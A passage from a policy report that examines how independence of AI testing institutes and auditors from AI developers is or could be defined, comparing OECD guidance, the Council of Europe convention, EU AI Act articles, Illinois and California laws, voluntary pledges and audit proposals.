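| Staff behaviour | Does the institute keep staff from testing a former employer's models for two years, and from testing those of a company with which they are discussing a job? | Staff declarations, compared with the list of who tested which model. |

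Some of these choices are debatable. Three years is long enough to outlast the anger over one report, but a government might reasonably prefer a different period. The two years for staff come from ISO's rule for certifiers. An institute with a dozen testers, half of whom came from the same developer, might have to postpone a test to comply. A benchmark could allow exceptions if the institute published them.

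The question on money also needs a definition of "benefits". An institute has to use a model to test it, and developers often don't charge testers for this. Free use during the test should probably be acceptable, since a developer that charged for it could limit the test by raising the price, but free use for the institute's other work is a gift.

The hypothetical institute described at the start has a head who serves a renewable two-year term, and its staff include six people on leave from a company whose models it tests.

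The institute would fail on staff if any of the six had tested their employer's models. It would pass on leadership if the head's contract defined the grounds for dismissal, even though the minister would still decide whether to renew the term. This is a weakness in the draft, and the question should require a single term or give the decision on renewal to someone else. The institute would not fail on transparency just because the company can read drafts, since developers can spot factual errors, but it would fail if there were no log. The minister could no longer say that the institute complies just because no company pays for it.

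The company can end the institute's access to its models with a month's notice. This is one of the institute's main vulnerabilities, but it does not appear in any of the answers because the OECD's five dimensions don't cover access. An energy regulator can usually order a company to supply data, so the OECD's guidance had no reason to protect it from losing the data after an unwelcome decision. A version for AI institutes would need a sixth question on whether any developer has refused, delayed or reduced access in the past two years, and whether the institute published the fact. The access agreements and a log of requests would provide the answer. Such a log would have shown AISI's loss of access to Anthropic's newest model in 2026 from the first day, without a leak to the press.

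### Whether the OECD is the right author

The OECD already has the guidance and the survey to build on, and its staff handle reports from developers. It also has experience reviewing individual regulators. When a regulator asks for a review, OECD staff and officials from regulators in other countries examine its role, resources, working methods and results, and publish their recommendations. They have reviewed Latvia's utilities regulator and Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, among others. The Irish case is encouraging because it shows that the method has already been used outside economic regulation.

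The guidance has not yet been extended to a body without legal powers. Parts of it protect decisions that an AI institute doesn't make, such as setting a price or granting a licence. In the draft above, though, only the question on transparency needed much rewriting, to cover a test report instead of a decision. Money, leadership and staff create the same problems for a tester as for a regulator. The serious gap is access, and one more question would largely fill it.

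Another objection is that the OECD's AI Principles are not binding. Neither is the 2012 recommendation on regulatory policy, and the 2014 principles and the 2017 guidance have even less formal standing. But the Basel Core Principles have influenced banking laws all over the world without being binding. Unlike the OECD's AI work, the Basel standard has an outside assessor with a list of criteria. The OECD could provide both without a treaty.

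China's absence is harder to deal with. China is not in the OECD, and a developer based there can't submit a Hiroshima report, because only organisations from OECD countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI (now part of the OECD's AI work) and countries that have adopted the AI Principles are eligible. Two members of the Network of AI institutes, Kenya and Singapore, are also outside the OECD. An OECD benchmark might therefore look to others like a rich countries' standard for judging everyone else's institutes. Much the same objection applies to the signatories of the Seoul Declaration.

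China is not a member of the OECD, but it has accepted OECD standards through the G20, which adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. Those principles were easy to accept because they demanded little. China would be less likely to let foreigners ask who can dismiss the head of its institute. But the institutes that test most of the leading models before release belong to OECD members, so a benchmark without China could still cover the reports that governments rely on most.

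The G7 and the OECD could start by adding three questions to the next version of the questionnaire, on whether outside testers were paid, how long they had access to the model and whether they could publish without approval. A company could answer them in a few minutes, and the answers would provide evidence that no international text now requires. Reviews of the institutes themselves would take more time, because a government would first have to volunteer its own institute.

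### The five questions for the three sets of texts

| | Hiroshima code and reporting framework | OECD AI Principles | OECD advice and indicators on regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | AI developers and, in the reports, companies that use AI. | AI actors and governments. | Governments and regulators with legal powers. |
| What criteria does it set? | Developers should use "independent external testing", with no definition. | None for an oversight body. | Regulators need clear roles, published reasons, secure funding, fixed terms for leaders and rules on staff conflicts. |
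| What evidence counts? | The company's own answers and links. | Governments' laws and policies on AI. | Laws, budgets, governments' survey answers and, in a review, interviews. |
| Who judges? | Nobody judges the substance. The OECD checks that reports are complete. | The OECD, which publishes an index of countries' progress. | The OECD scores the survey. Its staff and foreign regulators carry out reviews on request. |
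| What follows from failure? | The OECD may remove the organisation from its list. | A government may get a poor result in the index. | The regulator gets a poor score or a published recommendation, and keeps its powers. |

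## Independence rules in AI laws and in proposals for AI auditors

The texts from Seoul, Hiroshima and the OECD are voluntary, and they may not address independence only because the binding rules are in law. The EU's AI Act, an Illinois law and one treaty require certain people who oversee or check AI to be independent. The benchmark would already exist if any of these set out what an AI institute must do to be independent of the companies it tests.

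### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one mechanism to oversee compliance with the convention. These mechanisms must work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need (Council of the EU, 2024).

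The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) interprets "independently and impartially" as sufficient distance from the executive and the legislature. Even an oversight function embedded in a government body can meet this standard, since the report gives one as an example. The passage does not mention companies, so a mechanism with staff on leave from a developer would not clearly fail, though the ordinary meaning of "impartially" could be read to rule out favouring a company too.

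Article 26 might not apply to an AI institute. Governments may give the job to bodies they already have, such as data protection authorities, so the United Kingdom could ratify the convention without giving it to AISI. Article 16 calls for testing before first use "where appropriate" but doesn't specify who should do it. The convention also excludes activities related to protecting national security. Much of AISI's testing concerns cyberattacks and weapons, and a government could use this exclusion to keep that testing outside the convention.

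The convention is not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which doesn't count towards the three because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. The EU's 27 countries are members but don't plan to ratify separately, because the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) reserves the convention to the Union. The three ratifications therefore have to come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland.

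*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, explains the delay using the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law". By signing, a government gets credit for supporting a binding treaty without having to change its own laws yet. Signing does, however, oblige the government not to act to defeat the treaty's purpose.

Once the convention is in force, each party will have to report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, and parties should take its recommendations into account in good faith but aren't bound by them. Portfolio points out that the Conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. The EU also wants 27 votes in the Conference. If there were only five parties and the other four had one vote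 each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes on whether its own overseers were independent enough.

Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have all signed the treaty, and all four have AI institutes. If they ratified it, the Conference could recommend, without amending the treaty, that parties read "independently and impartially" to include independence from AI developers.

### The AI Act's rules for authorities, certifiers and experts

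The EU will implement the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, according to the Council of the EU. The Act has a separate independence rule for each of three groups: national authorities, certifiers, and experts who evaluate the most general models.

Under Article 70 of the EU AI Act, each EU country must designate authorities to enforce the Act, and they must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The country must give them adequate money and enough permanently available staff who understand AI in depth. Every two years, it must report to the European Commission on whether these resources are adequate. The rule resembles the IAEA's requirement but is much less detailed. It doesn't require a minimum term for an authority's head, a budget outside the control of ministries that promote AI, or limits on the work of staff who come from developers.

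EU lawmakers had a stronger model in EU data protection law, which requires supervisory authorities to act with "complete independence". In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had broken this rule by letting state governments scrutinise the data protection authorities that oversee private companies. The court found that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the rule, without proof that a government had changed a decision. Article 70 of the AI Act omits the word "complete", so a court might tolerate more ministerial control over an AI authority. But the Commission can take a country to court for breaching Article 70, which is a harsher consequence than a poor grade from the IMF.

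Article 31 contains the Act's most detailed independence rule. It applies to notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems and usually follow ISO's standards for certifiers and inspectors. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, and they may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement.

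Article 31's requirements are close to ISO's type A, but they let a notified body use a system it needs for its own operations. This would be more practical than ISO's ban on use for Alder, the invented evaluator that might use a commercial language model to grade answers. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body.

However, notified bodies don't examine the models that AI institutes care about most. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, don't need a notified body's approval. Notified bodies assess systems for particular uses, such as identifying people by their faces, and the makers of many other high-risk systems may assess their own. Lawmakers would not need new criteria to extend the independence rule to people who test general-purpose models.

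Article 92 sets the rule for general-purpose models. The AI Office may evaluate a model itself, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. These experts must meet the conditions for membership of the EU's scientific panel on AI, which include independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Because of the word "any", a paid consultant to a small medical AI company would probably be ineligible to evaluate OpenAI's models. The Act doesn't specify how long ago a job with a provider must have ended.

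Under Article 92, the developer neither chooses nor pays the tester. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, which addresses the problem AISI had in September 2026. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU. The Act doesn't require it to test every new model before release.

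### The AI Office under its own law

Article 70 applies only to national authorities, so the AI Office doesn't have to comply with it. The Office belongs to the Commission department for digital policy, which also funds AI computing centres and encourages companies to adopt AI. Some of the Office's units work on safety and compliance, while others promote innovation.

If Article 70 did apply, the Office could probably comply, because the article doesn't prohibit this arrangement. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from governments, and officials must tell the Commission about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. These rules give the Office more formal protection than AISI has. The Office would do worse against the IAEA's advice on budgets, because its department also promotes AI.

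The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. An unfavourable evaluation of an American model could come in the middle of a dispute over tariffs, and the same commissioners would be responsible for both. They might see an advantage in waiting a month, even if the US government had not asked them to.

Defenders of the arrangement can point to competition law. The Commission has enforced it for decades while also promoting European industry, and it has fined both European and American companies very large sums. That is evidence of actual independence. The AI Office has no similar record yet, since the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models only began in August 2026. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the Office has enough powers and resources. Because the Office is part of the Commission, this evaluation can't replace an outside review.

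### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is realistic for a field with few evaluators, but the developer sets the terms it offers them. If it offered two days of access and a contract that banned publication, the good evaluators might decline, and the developer could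 then claim the exemption.

The Code's rules for the period after release are more useful. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must follow conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. This protection may matter more to an AI evaluator than a fixed term for its director. But it applies to models already on the market, so a developer that disliked a report could probably still choose a friendlier evaluator to test its next model before release.

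### Illinois and its auditors

The closest thing to a binding rule in the United States is an Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, they must hire a third party every year for an "independent audit".

The definitions section doesn't define "independent", but the section on audits contains several rules that an outsider could check:

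- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the safety of advanced models.
- The audit report must name the people who worked on it, explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts those people have.

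The law bans financial interests but doesn't define the term. Because it allows fees, an auditor that earned most of its income from one developer would probably comply. The ban also applies to "the third party", which seems to mean the auditing organisation rather than its staff. An employee who still owned shares in the developer from her old job there would have to disclose a conflict, but the law wouldn't clearly disqualify her.

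American accounting law has two independence rules that the Illinois audit section lacks. Since 2002, it has barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and it has required the lead partner to rotate off the audit after five years. The Illinois section does require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which for accountants include independence. A court might therefore read some of the accounting profession's rules into the law, but it isn't obvious that they would bind an AI evaluator with no accountants on its staff.

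The developer also partly controls publication. It must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state gets a redacted copy, and if it asks to see the report, that access is also subject to redactions. A separate provision exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to hold some. It would have been better to give officials a clear right to the full text so that they could check the redactions.

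The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for information that a rival or a hostile government would want, but they could leave the auditor with no copy of the evidence behind a finding that the developer later disputes.

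The Illinois audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include writing a safety framework, following it and publishing reports on new models. The auditor reads the test reports but, like the certifier of an AI management system, can do its work without running a model. The law requires developers to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators helped assess a model's risks, but its ban on financial interests doesn't apply to those evaluators, who run the tests.

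Illinois goes further than the other states with laws on advanced models by requiring independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, notes that the earlier California and New York laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties but don't require an audit. The Illinois law could influence a federal one. A developer may comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if the state has found that the federal requirements, including those for independent audits, are substantially equivalent to or stricter than Illinois's.

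### California's verification organisations

California passed SB 813 in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must act by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations". The official summary describes these as entities with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will convene working groups to help identify standards and develop procedures and criteria. The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

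The meaning of "independent" in California will probably depend largely on what the agency writes. An early version of the bill would have had the attorney general make conflict-of-interest rules for private certifiers. It would also have had courts presume, in lawsuits over injury or property damage, that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The presumption does not appear in the summary of the final version.

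Later drafts of SB 813 were conditional on the passage of AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors. The California Assembly's analysis of one of these drafts describes a state commission that would have set standards for assessments and procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. The final summary of SB 813 includes neither the commission nor the condition. A register from which auditors can be removed would suit an independence benchmark, because an auditor that hid a conflict of interest could lose the right to work. California's agency could still adopt something similar for the organisations it designates.

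### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is legally unenforceable. Because it doesn't require anyone to be audited, it would have difficulty qualifying as a federal substitute for the Illinois law.

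In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could learn much more than one who gets a finished model for two weeks. She could see which tests the developer ran and then left out of its report, or whether managers overruled a safety team. But she would also spend every day with people whose work she had to judge, and she might come to like them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long faced this problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants. It has traditionally moved them to another site after at most seven years. It also hires, pays and assigns them.

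Who employs the evaluators would make a large difference to the AI pledges. If Anthropic selected and paid its evaluators, it could decline to renew the contract of one who wrote an unfavorable report. The evaluators would then be in much the same position as the auditors that Swiss banks chose and paid. If a government agency such as CAISI sent them, Anthropic would lose that leverage, but the evaluators would work for a body that advocates for American interests. Alternatively, the company could pay into a fund and let an outside board choose the evaluators. In each case the company could still end the arrangement, because only its own promise obliges it to admit them.

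### Proposals for a profession of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal. It recommends that private auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, using deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, developers currently grant such access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

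The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for advanced AI in general. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

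The levels broadly measure how much an auditor has to take on trust, not its independence. A developer could give complete access to a consultancy it partly owned. The consultancy would be hard to deceive, but it might not want to report what it found. Brundage and colleagues therefore set separate conditions for independence. Auditors must be "free from commercial or political influence" and disclose their financial relationships. They should work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. They should also be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking only those the company prefers.

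The rule on standard terms is the most original of these. If every auditor has the same right to publish and the same minimum period of access, a developer gains less by replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. The executive summary doesn't specify how long the cooling-off periods should last, so a regulator that adopted the proposal would have to decide.

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have earned large consulting fees from it. The board inspects accounting firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. An AI version would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would settle two of the questions that a benchmark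 has to answer, namely who judges auditors and what happens to those that fail.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models. Such organisations would gain customers if audits became normal, but strict rules on payment and staff would burden them. Their support for those rules is therefore more persuasive than their support for more auditing.

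The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has also written a voluntary standard, AEF-1, for the access, transparency and independence of third-party evaluations. It shows that evaluators can agree on independence as well as on method. But evaluators write the standard and apply it to themselves, so it has the same weakness as one that the AI institutes might write for themselves. Developers also don't have to accept it when they negotiate access.

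### Pooled funding

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One way is for developers to pay into a shared fund. Suppose four developers each contribute $3 million a year, and a board with no developers on it chooses the evaluators. One evaluator, Alder, receives $1 million from the fund to test a developer's model and reports that its safeguards are weak. The developer can't withhold the fee or give next year's contract to someone else.

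The scheme works only if developers can't leave it. With a voluntary fund, each company could threaten to withdraw its $3 million after a bad report, and the loss would affect every evaluator the fund supports. A levy set by law avoids this, and the accounting oversight board already gets most of its money from one. If the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, appointed the fund's board, the developers would lose direct control over Alder's contract but keep some influence over who got it.

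Pooled funding doesn't guarantee access. The developer in the example could pay its share on time and still send Alder the model only a week before release, so pooled funding would work best alongside a legal right of access to the model, like the Commission's under Article 92.

### The shortage of qualified testers

The main practical objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude most of the few people who can do the work. A rule against recent industry experience could leave testing to people who are independent but have never trained a large model, and who might therefore miss important behaviour.

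This is a good argument against excluding people because of their past employers, but a weak one against most of the other rules. A ban on paying for favourable results doesn't disqualify any experts, and neither does a right to publish, a log of the changes a developer asked for, or a limit on owning shares in the company under test. A benchmark could adopt all of these now and be more cautious about restricting staff based on past employers.

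A rule on staff excludes fewer people if it applies only to each tester's former employer. If an evaluator has twenty testers who all left the industry within the past two years, four from each of five developers, a rule against all recent industry employees would exclude all twenty. A rule against testing a former employer's models would exclude only four from any one test, leaving sixteen. However, some of the sixteen may still own shares in a competitor of the company they are testing, which gives them a reason to be too harsh. Article 31 of the AI Act covers this by requiring independence from competitors as well, and a benchmark for evaluators should do the same.

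Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. An evaluator could then use a specialist from a university instead of someone who had just left the developer. If every available expert had a conflict of interest, a benchmark could apply the IAEA's rules for advisers, provided that someone other than the developer confirmed that no better candidate was available.

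The shortage may also ease once the law creates steady demand for audits. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to have an audit every year, which gives auditors more reason to hire and train people than occasional invitations do. But the law applies to only a few very large companies, so an auditor could still depend heavily on one of them, even with more trained staff.

### Whom the rules bind

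AI law contains binding independence rules, so the claim that no benchmark exists is too broad. But no rule in force both applies across national borders and defines what makes government testers such as AISI and CAISI independent of developers.

| Rule | Does it bind public testers? | Does it bind private testers? | Does it cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, Article 26 | Only if a party makes its institute an oversight mechanism. The convention is not in force. | Not directly. | Yes, between parties, once it is in force. |
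| AI Act, Article 70 | It binds national authorities that enforce the Act, but not the AI Office. | No. | Yes, within the EU. |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Only public bodies that certify high-risk systems. | Yes, if they certify high-risk systems. | Yes, within the EU. |
| AI Act, Article 92 | It binds experts the Commission appoints, but not the AI Office's own staff. | Only those the Commission appoints. | Yes, for models on the EU market, including foreign ones. |
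| Code of Practice | No. | Indirectly. Developers that sign agree to use independent evaluators. | Yes, for models on the EU market, if the developer has signed. |
| Illinois SB 315 | No. | Yes, from 2028, for auditors but not for those who test models. | No. |
| California SB 813 | No. | Only organisations that seek designation. | No. |
| White House accord and embedded-evaluator pledges | No. | No. They are promises by developers. | No. |
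| *Frontier AI Auditing* and AEF-1 | No. | Only if evaluators or developers adopt them. | They could, since neither depends on one country's law. |
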